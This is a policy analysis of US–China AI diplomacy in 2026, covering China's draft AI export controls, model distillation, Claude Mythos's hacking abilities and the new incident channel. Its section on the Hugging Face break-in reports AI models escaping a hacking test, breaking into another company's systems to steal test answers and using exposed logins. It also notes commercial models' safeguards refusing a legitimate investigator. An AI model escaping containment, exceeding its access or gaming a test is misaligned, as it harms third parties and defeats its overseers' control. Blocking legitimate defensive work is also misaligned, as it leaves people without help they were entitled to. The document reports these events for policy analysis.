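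On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. It would ban the export of six and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The banned group includes AI that writes malicious code, keeps altering it to avoid detection, and can attack critical infrastructure. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry as saying that such tools could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors obtained them, a reason an American official could also have given.

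A large model falls into the licensed group if it meets any of three tests: training used at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of performance or use. ChinaTalk found that in October no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, but four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third test could catch almost any successful model because the draft does not say whose rankings count.

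The draft restricts such a model more or less strictly depending on how the model leaves the country. The table draws on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and, for servers abroad, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app or paid connection, with the weights kept in China | No control |
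| By downloading weights that are already public | No control |
| By downloading weights that the developer newly publishes | Automatic licence |
| On servers abroad that the Chinese developer owns | Automatic licence possible |
| On other companies' servers abroad, or by licensing the weights | Ordinary licence |

A Chinese company would therefore need full permission to give its weights to a single foreign customer, but would only have to file a form to release them to everyone. This makes little sense as a measure against proliferation, and more sense as a way to protect intellectual property and support China's strategy of winning users through open models. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as mainly about intellectual property, and those on hacking tools as mainly about security.

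Even the security controls have a gap. The draft puts AI that helps find software flaws in the licensed group, not the banned one, so its wording would apparently let a company publish such a model under an automatic licence unless the model also met the definition of a malicious-code generator. The draft also exempts any listed AI technology, including a banned one, once it is public.

The licences' practical effect depends largely on how automatic they are. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has never used automatic licences for technology, and that for imported goods they usually take ten working days. He expects the ministry to monitor open releases and not obstruct them, but says it could later use the same procedure to delay or block one. That would give Beijing a legal way to stop a dangerous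 model before publication, which it lacked before, and an agreement with Washington could make use of it.

The draft is not yet law, and the public consultation closed in mid-November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an editorial defending the draft, argues that the danger comes from the "uncontrolled and unregulated proliferation of cutting-edge technologies".

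So neither government has a rule that stops a developer from publishing dangerous weights. American policy on Chinese open models is also inconsistent. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, while Amazon's cloud service began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

### Distillation

Chip rules and access rules both assume that the ability stays in the model. Distillation moves some of it out through the answers. It takes roughly five steps:

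1. The developer of the weaker model, the "student", opens accounts with the company that runs the stronger one, the "teacher". If the company bars users from the developer's country, it goes through resellers or intermediaries.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of questions, chosen to cover the skills it wants.
3. It records the answers and, where it can get them, the reasoning that led to them.
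4. It throws out bad answers, such as programs that don't run.
5. It trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the student takes a question and the answer so far, and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the sum of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word the teacher used. If the student gave that word a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3; at 0.8, it is 0.2. After enough examples, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, including on questions that nobody asked the teacher.

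Distillation requires a student model that is already capable. Kyle Chan of Brookings explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation helps with post-training, the stage that refines how a model does particular tasks. Pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities, still requires a great deal of computing power.

In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint notice. The agencies said the activity had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The companies had allegedly bought premium subscriptions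 in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and sent requests by several routes to get around restrictions.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that everyone uses, and said American developers had distilled Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The last claim has some support, as Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Meta had used Alibaba's Qwen, among other models, in training one of its own. Both cases involve the same technique, so the dispute is over permission. Alibaba publishes Qwen for others to use, whereas the American companies forbid competitors to train on their models' answers.

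How much the Chinese companies gained is harder to establish. Anthropic says it disrupted unauthorised distillation by several of them, and OpenAI linked part of an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvements to changes in the model's design and denies that they came from distillation. Both could have contributed, and outsiders can't separate their effects without seeing the training data.

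If the student model's developer publishes its weights, limits on spread become harder to maintain, because some of the teacher model's ability is then available without the teacher's filters.

### How far behind the followers are

Analysts usually measure the gap between two groups of models in months, from when the leading group first reached a certain score on a test to when the other group matched it. The size of the gap therefore depends on which test they use.

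In July, The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, in line with Finke's estimate. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so the figure is also a rough guide to how far open models trail closed American ones. The gap may have shrunk since then. The Straits Times, reporting on the October draft, wrote that Chinese start-ups had made significant progress in catching up over the summer.

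The gap looks tiny on another common measure, the Arena ratings, which come from people who compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Stanford University's AI Index found the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. On a rating of around 1,500, that lead is about 40 points, which means that users would prefer the American model's answer roughly 56 per cent of the time. The ratings measure which chatbot people prefer, and are weak evidence of which model is better at dangerous tasks such as breaking into a bank's systems.

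These figures may understate the gap to the most dangerous models. The public cannot rate a model like Mythos because its developer restricts access to it. Developers also tend to train for well-known benchmarks, and a model that does well on them may do worse on unfamiliar work. Neither figure measures hacking ability separately, so the gap there could be longer or shorter.

Seven months is short by the standards of diplomacy. If a closed model first showed a dangerous hacking ability in January and the two governments began negotiating the same day, an open model could match it by August, given a seven-month lag. The single sentence on nuclear weapons agreed in Lima took more than a year to negotiate. At that pace, even an agreement that brief would come after anyone could download a model with the ability.

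An agreement that named particular models, or set its limit at a level of ability that was advanced when talks began, would be out of date by the time it was signed. Negotiators would do better to agree on a test that any future model must pass before its developer publishes the weights, much as the scientists at Ditchley Park proposed in 2023. The test would have to apply to companies that are catching up as well as to the leaders. Since most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and the leading American ones do not, much of the immediate burden would fall on China.

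The lag does at least give software makers some months to repair flaws before open models can find them.

### Whether controls help or hinder a deal

Supporters of American controls argue that they gain time and give Washington something to trade. The best evidence that the controls constrain China is that its largest training runs use around a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations that, according to Colville, OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese delegation in Geneva also repeatedly raised the export controls, which is a strong sign that they hurt China.

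There are early signs that the new rule on rented chips hurts too. VOA reports that people familiar with the companies told Reuters that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, could slip into 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power. These are forecasts by unnamed people, some of whom may want the rule relaxed. GLM-5.5 was due in November and was already late a week after the rule took effect. Existing suppliers have until February to get permission, so the rule is unlikely to explain all of that delay.

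After nearly four years of controls, Chinese models were only about seven months behind American ones, which is a problem for this argument. Supporters can reply that China would be level or ahead without the controls, which is possible but can't be tested. Judging by the figures, a shortage of chips seems to have limited the size of Chinese models more than their ability. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference with efficient designs and, if the US agencies are right, with distillation.

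A control also gives a government bargaining power only if the government is willing to lift it. Washington refused to exchange chips for safety measures in 2024. In 2026 it unilaterally eased the limit on the H200 and then tightened the limit on rentals. Beijing could reasonably conclude that American chip policy depends on American politics and that concessions on AI safety would not change it much.

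Critics argue that controls push China to make its own chips. Bessent's account of the H200 supports this argument, because Chinese companies held back from buying the chip even when they could. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. But China announced its ambition to make advanced chips in 2015, long before the controls, so the controls may have sped up that effort but did not start it. The weak demand for the H200 also suggests that relaxing controls now would not reverse the effort.

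The critics also argue that controls lead Beijing to see any American safety proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Chinese statements fit this argument well. The commerce ministry answered the distillation notice by accusing Washington of seeking "technological hegemony", and in the same statement said it was willing to discuss AI as equals. China's foreign and commerce ministries also opposed the rule on rented chips, which BIS released three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead, and Xi used it to call for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times (2026). So controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, though Chinese officials have good reason to suspect that American proposals serve US chip policy.

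The controls may not give Washington leverage for long. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that China's chip industry still cannot supply enough computing power for training. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, American chips will be worth much less to Beijing, and Washington will have missed its best chance to trade access to them for limits on what Chinese companies publish.

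## April to August 2026: Claude Mythos and the agreement to resume talks

In early 2026 the second round of AI talks still had no date. On 7 April Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous to release, and within six weeks Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would talk about AI.

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated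 testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The programme, called Project Glasswing, later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to Brookings. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no interest in using them safely. It also wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI, which was unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

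The British government's AI Security Institute confirmed much of the claim about attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It gave the model exercises that required breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. Mythos completed 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But no one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside.

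Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separately assesses Mythos's ability to find software flaws and its ability to write programs that exploit them. On about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools. A start-up claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

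If that is right, some ability to find flaws had already spread, and withholding Mythos mainly delayed the spread of the ability to turn flaws into working attacks. If the earlier trend held, other leading models would catch up by about November.

### Different fears in Washington and Beijing

American officials worried that criminals or terrorists might use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system, as Lawder reported for Reuters. Bessent called it a "step change in the power of one large language model". Sullivan had found Trump's team uninterested in AI talks during the transition, but he told the Los Angeles Times that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

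Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, withhold them from China, and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics exposed. By August they saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and were considering countermeasures, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, citing Bloomberg. Remler, the former State Department official who was in Geneva, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair".

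The same model therefore alarmed the two governments for different reasons. Washington talked about gangs getting hold of it, while Beijing was at least as worried that Americans already had it. An agreement on non-state actors would not address Beijing's worry about American access, but it might still be useful to China because Chinese banks are as attractive to thieves as banks elsewhere.

At a closed-door track 2 meeting in Singapore that spring, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials to give China access to Mythos, and the company refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The request alarmed staff at the National Security Council. If the officials were right about Beijing,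 track 2 served its purpose by letting the Chinese government ask without being officially tied to the answer.

Anthropic had reason to refuse. In November 2025 it had reported that hackers affiliated with China had used AI to run a largely autonomous spying campaign against 30 organisations, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. A model that helps a Chinese bank repair its software would also help a Chinese intelligence service break into an American bank. But refusal also weakens the defence of shared systems. Chinese users of Linux can install the repairs that Glasswing produces, but Chinese makers of telephone equipment cannot use Mythos to check their own code. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, suggested after the summit that Washington consider extending protection to China for purely defensive uses. Brookings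 later quoted him as calling Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive".

### The Beijing summit

Two American officials said before the trip that Trump would put AI at the forefront of his talks with Xi but that substantive commitments were unlikely, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Another official told reporters that the White House wanted a communication channel for AI but had not decided how formal it should be.

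On 14 May, the first day of the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would agree on a "protocol" of good practice to stop non-state actors from obtaining powerful models, as Lawder reported. He also said in the interview that the United States would put its own best practices and "U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interpreted this remark as a bid to write the world's rules. Chinese officials could accept a joint protocol against criminals but were unlikely to accept an American standard for everyone.

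Trump said on the way home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Asked whether he had raised cyberattacks, he said that he had and that Xi had brought up American ones. "What they do, we do too," he added. CSIS calls this a notable public concession. Neither president was offering to restrain his own hackers, so an agreement could not cover cyberattacks by either government.

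The written record contains much less. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. It does not mention AI. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, lists outcomes from the Chinese foreign minister's briefing of 15 May, and AI is not among them either.

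Beijing confirmed the dialogue on 19 May. In reply to a question at a daily briefing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The report of his remarks does not mention a protocol, a date or non-state actors. Guo gave no purpose for the dialogue, although an American minister had announced one on television. The Chinese account of the Woodside summit in 2023 had been just as vague, and the talks that followed went badly.

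### Why no forum existed before September

Bessent said in May that meetings could start within four to eight weeks. On 21 July, after that time had passed, Reuters' *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* reported that the governments had still not settled the agenda, the place or most of the participants.

Chinese officials wanted to know the agenda before deciding whom to send, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). This caused part of the delay, because an agenda also depends on who will discuss it. A finance official and an expert on testing models would prepare for different meetings. One of Reuters' sources expected Beijing to take another month to choose which ministries would take part.

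The American side had no obvious office to prepare for the talks. Bessent was in charge because the AI dialogue had grown out of the trade negotiations he led. As the Asia Society points out, the Treasury had not been a major player in AI policy, and he had a small staff to coordinate everyone else. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the best testers, but in April the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. The administration was also still working out its own policy, as its abrupt June order on foreign access to Anthropic's models had shown, so it would have struggled to tell China what American best practices were.

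Xi's visit to Washington, planned for 24 September, gave both sides a deadline but also a reason to wait, since governments like to save agreements for summits. The AI dialogue had neither a name nor a chair on the Chinese side. Trade was further along: the two presidents had chartered the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment in May, with at least an outline of what each would do.

Beijing's public tone hardened as the visit approached. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and often used to signal official thinking, demanded that Washington first prove that American AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules as others. It also called for the two sides to jointly distinguish real security threats from mere competition. Preparations continued, so these may have been opening bids more than conditions. In early September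 Reuters reported that China might send Vice-Premier He Lifeng or Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership whose responsibilities include technology. A White House official told Reuters that no meeting was scheduled for mid-September.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

While officials were choosing delegates, an accident gave them a concrete case to discuss. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts open models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent reached some internal datasets and passwords but did not tamper with the models the public downloads. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, or whether the agent ran on an open-weight model or a commercial one whose safeguards someone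 had bypassed with prompts.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a group of its own models. Its researchers had been testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it never meant to release, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them. OpenAI had noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face was already containing it by the time the two companies made contact. OpenAI later added that during the incident the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services, with login details they had found exposed online.

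Nobody had stolen or published these models, so the capability had not spread to a new owner. The incident matters to diplomacy because for days the victim did not know who had attacked it. If the test answers had been on a Chinese company's servers, Chinese investigators might have traced a skilled attack to an American company whose tools Beijing already feared, and could easily have taken it for a government operation. Washington might have prevented retaliation by promptly explaining that a test had gone wrong and that the models were now shut off.

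Such a warning would work only if the company recognised the problem quickly and told its government, and if Beijing believed the warning. American and Chinese experts who ran an exercise in Thailand in 2024 realised that nobody would believe a weapon's malfunction was an accident. OpenAI has asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what its models did and publish the findings. A foreign government would probably want similar evidence much sooner.

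The investigation also produced an argument for open models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. An agreement to keep capable hacking models from being published would need to give defenders another way to get this kind of help.

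### What the talks should attempt

Americans disagreed about whether to hold talks, but not along party lines. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue, and the Republican James Lankford supported one. The Democrat Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that it would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control attaché in Beijing, who argued that talks show Americans where Chinese AI is going and what its vulnerabilities are, and spoke of learning "how to exploit" them. Her argument may persuade a sceptical senator, but it would also give a Chinese delegate good reason to say little. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem with arms inspections.

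Among those who favoured talks, the main dispute was over bargaining. Six days before the leaders met, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the purpose should not be to negotiate specific outcomes. Their July commentary for Brookings proposed that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare methods for testing models and reducing a few risks, such as hacking, help with weapons, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for the other's action. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls, access to American models and pressure on China's open models off the agenda, and postpone discussion of red lines until the two sides trusted each other more.

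This is partly what the Americans tried in Geneva, where the Chinese talked about chips anyway. In 2026, however, China wanted to learn something from the Americans. Analysts told Reuters that Beijing's priorities were Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open models. The plan would allow discussion of how companies test models before release, but exclude much of the rest. Chinese delegates could well conclude, as they did in Geneva, that the agenda was American.

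Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whose term MacCarthy and Schonander borrow, favours "parallel" action, in which neither government's safeguards depend on the other's. A failed meeting would then do much less damage. After Geneva, both governments put testing for dangerous capabilities into their 2025 action plans even though they had stopped holding AI talks. But parallel action is weakest against spread to non-state actors, because a gang needs only one published model. If American companies withhold a dangerous model and a Chinese company releases an equally capable one, American restraint will only have delayed the spread. A government that foresees this may want a promise from the other side before it restrains its own companies.

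Triolo thinks the dialogue could go further by setting up a "crisis management mechanism" and defining red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, the theft of models and their use by third parties. A crisis mechanism would avoid the main problem in Geneva, because both sides would benefit and neither would have to accept a limit or discuss chips. Red lines would be harder to agree on, because a ban on stealing models would mostly constrain China, and a limit on cyber operations would constrain both countries' intelligence services, which Trump had just described as doing the same things. Triolo did not expect quick results. He told Reuters in July that the first meeting might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

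McGuire, who wants limits on both countries but lighter ones on the United States, would keep the safety talks separate from export controls. He wants to tighten those controls and believes this would not rule out cooperation. The Geneva talks weaken his case, since the existing controls were enough to derail them. The uneven terms would also confirm the Chinese suspicion, which Sullivan described, that American proposals for limits are traps. Beijing could reply that the leading country should accept the tighter limit. McGuire's position has the strength of aiming at an actual restriction, whereas experts could exchange testing methods for years without stopping any dangerous releases.

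People drew different lessons from Geneva about who should attend. MacCarthy and Schonander describe American technical experts facing Chinese political officials. The Asia Society faults both delegations, arguing that the channel failed mainly because general diplomats and security staff ran it without backing from an institution that could test AI models or had authority over them. Both accounts suggest sending senior officials together with specialists. The American specialists could include staff from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. By July, one of Reuters' sources said, China was the side that wanted technical rather than political talks, although Beijing was itself rumoured to be considering Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's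 most senior leaders, to head its team.

Chinese scholars proposed a wider agenda than most Americans did. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the two sides could compare how they manage AI's effects on society, such as youth employment, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He also suggested leaving chips to separate meetings to improve the atmosphere, which is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander want. The Fudan researchers accepted Bessent's focus on non-state actors as a shared threat, and listed cyberattacks, attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons as dangers to prevent. But they called chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. If Chinese officials agree, moving chips to separate meetings will not stop Beijing from judging the AI talks by them.

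## September to December 2026: the US–China dialogue and what it has agreed

Official AI talks resumed in New York on 20 September 2026, 28 months after the Geneva meeting. By early December Trump and Xi had met twice more, and both governments had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other of incidents. Neither had announced a joint limit on what companies may build, sell or publish.

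### New York: a proposal made during trade talks

The AI discussion was part of the eighth round of trade consultations between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's statement was mostly about trade and included no agenda or list of delegates. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) put AI in the headline but described the exchanges only as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

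Bessent was more forthcoming, saying the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents related to national security, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which draws on Reuters, a government could warn that it had detected a rogue AI system operating somewhere in the world, or explain that one of its own autonomous systems had done something that looked like an attack. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted.

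Stanciuc also notes that the proposal left out chip controls, which had dominated the Geneva talks. But Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for that week's summit.

Using the trade consultations for the AI talks settled the summer's argument over whom to send and tied the talks to existing regular meetings. But a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could now interrupt the AI talks too, much as American charges against Chinese officers ended the joint cyber working group's meetings in 2014.

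### Washington: two announcements

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today's reprint, *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), covers tariffs, coal and the lease of two giant pandas before AI, which comes last.

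China published its own account the next day. The table compares the American wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Chinese name for the dialogue comes from the foreign ministry, quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

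| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
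| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of this; uses "artificial intelligence" |

"Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

The two governments' accounts differ on the name but otherwise match much more closely than their accounts of Woodside or Geneva did. They are parallel statements announcing a communication channel, so they fall under the two least constraining types of arrangement on a scale from a hotline to an enforced treaty. Neither government promised to report any particular incident.

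Neither text mentions non-state actors, weapons or the release of models. The protocol against non-state actors that Bessent promised in May is also missing, so the governments have put nothing in writing about the spread of dangerous capabilities.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If a military AI system malfunctions, officials may therefore have two channels to choose from, and will need to know beforehand which to use.

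### Bessent's agenda for November

The channel was still at an early stage after the summit. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) described the notification system as one Washington had yet to propose. The governments had presumably agreed on the idea and left the details for later.

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that, besides the alert channel, he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against "illusions about the differences" between the two countries. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*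 (2026) summarises the full speech, most of which concerned trade.

An exchange of practices would require more of both sides than a channel. But Bessent only expected such an exchange, and EconoTimes points out that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority as subjects. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to the same outlet that the two sides start by exchanging a little non-sensitive technical information. For example, American officials could explain how they check whether prompting can overcome a model's refusals, without disclosing their classified hacking benchmark.

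A formal November round probably did not take place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had announced no separate date for it, and no public report of a meeting of officials seems to have appeared since. Officials could have met privately in Shenzhen, where Bessent accompanied Trump. The Korea Times had assumed in September that the promised "exchange" would be the presidents' meeting. If so, the governments kept their promise, but the presidents also had trade and Taiwan to discuss and could hardly have compared methods for testing models.

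### Shenzhen: an understanding without a text

Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, three days after the US tightened its rules on rented chips. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in two ways in the interview, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. In the first, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

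These are different promises. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. Bessent's first version would require someone to take part in each decision to fire, while the second would let the gun fire by itself, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation. Neither version defines "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a computer is involved but has little control over the decision.

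No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times, Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but did not mention military decisions. The White House did not reply when Frudd's newspaper, The Epoch Times, asked for more details. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

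Bessent's account is plausible, because China had already accepted human control over nuclear decisions at Lima in 2024 and Beijing does not appear to have denied the new understanding. But Xi's words in Shenzhen are weak confirmation, because he had used almost the same phrase beside Trump in September. The Americans have also previously reported an agreement that does not appear in the Chinese texts. In September the White House announced that both leaders would say "super intelligence", but Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence".

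For now, the promise is only one minister's report of a conversation. If China published the same promise, it would become a mutual political commitment that is more constraining than anything agreed in Washington and covers far more than the sentence from Lima.

The understanding may not require either military to change its plans. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, partly to preserve human accountability for military AI, have not passed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Liao supports the understanding because, without clear limits, commanders under pressure may simply follow the AI's recommendations.

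Unofficial talks had already produced more precise wording. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals that two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published shortly before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term for very different levels of autonomy. Neither government has adopted these proposals.

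Like the Lima sentence, even a precise version would have no bearing on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

### How an incident channel works

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. The following year, the US and Soviet governments installed a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It was never a telephone and carried typed messages, because a written text is harder to misunderstand than hurried interpretation.

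The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. He used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were flying. Soviet commanders could see them but had no other quick way of learning their purpose.

A communication link alone does not oblige either side to use it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. This gave officials a threshold for notification, so they did not have to invent one during an emergency.

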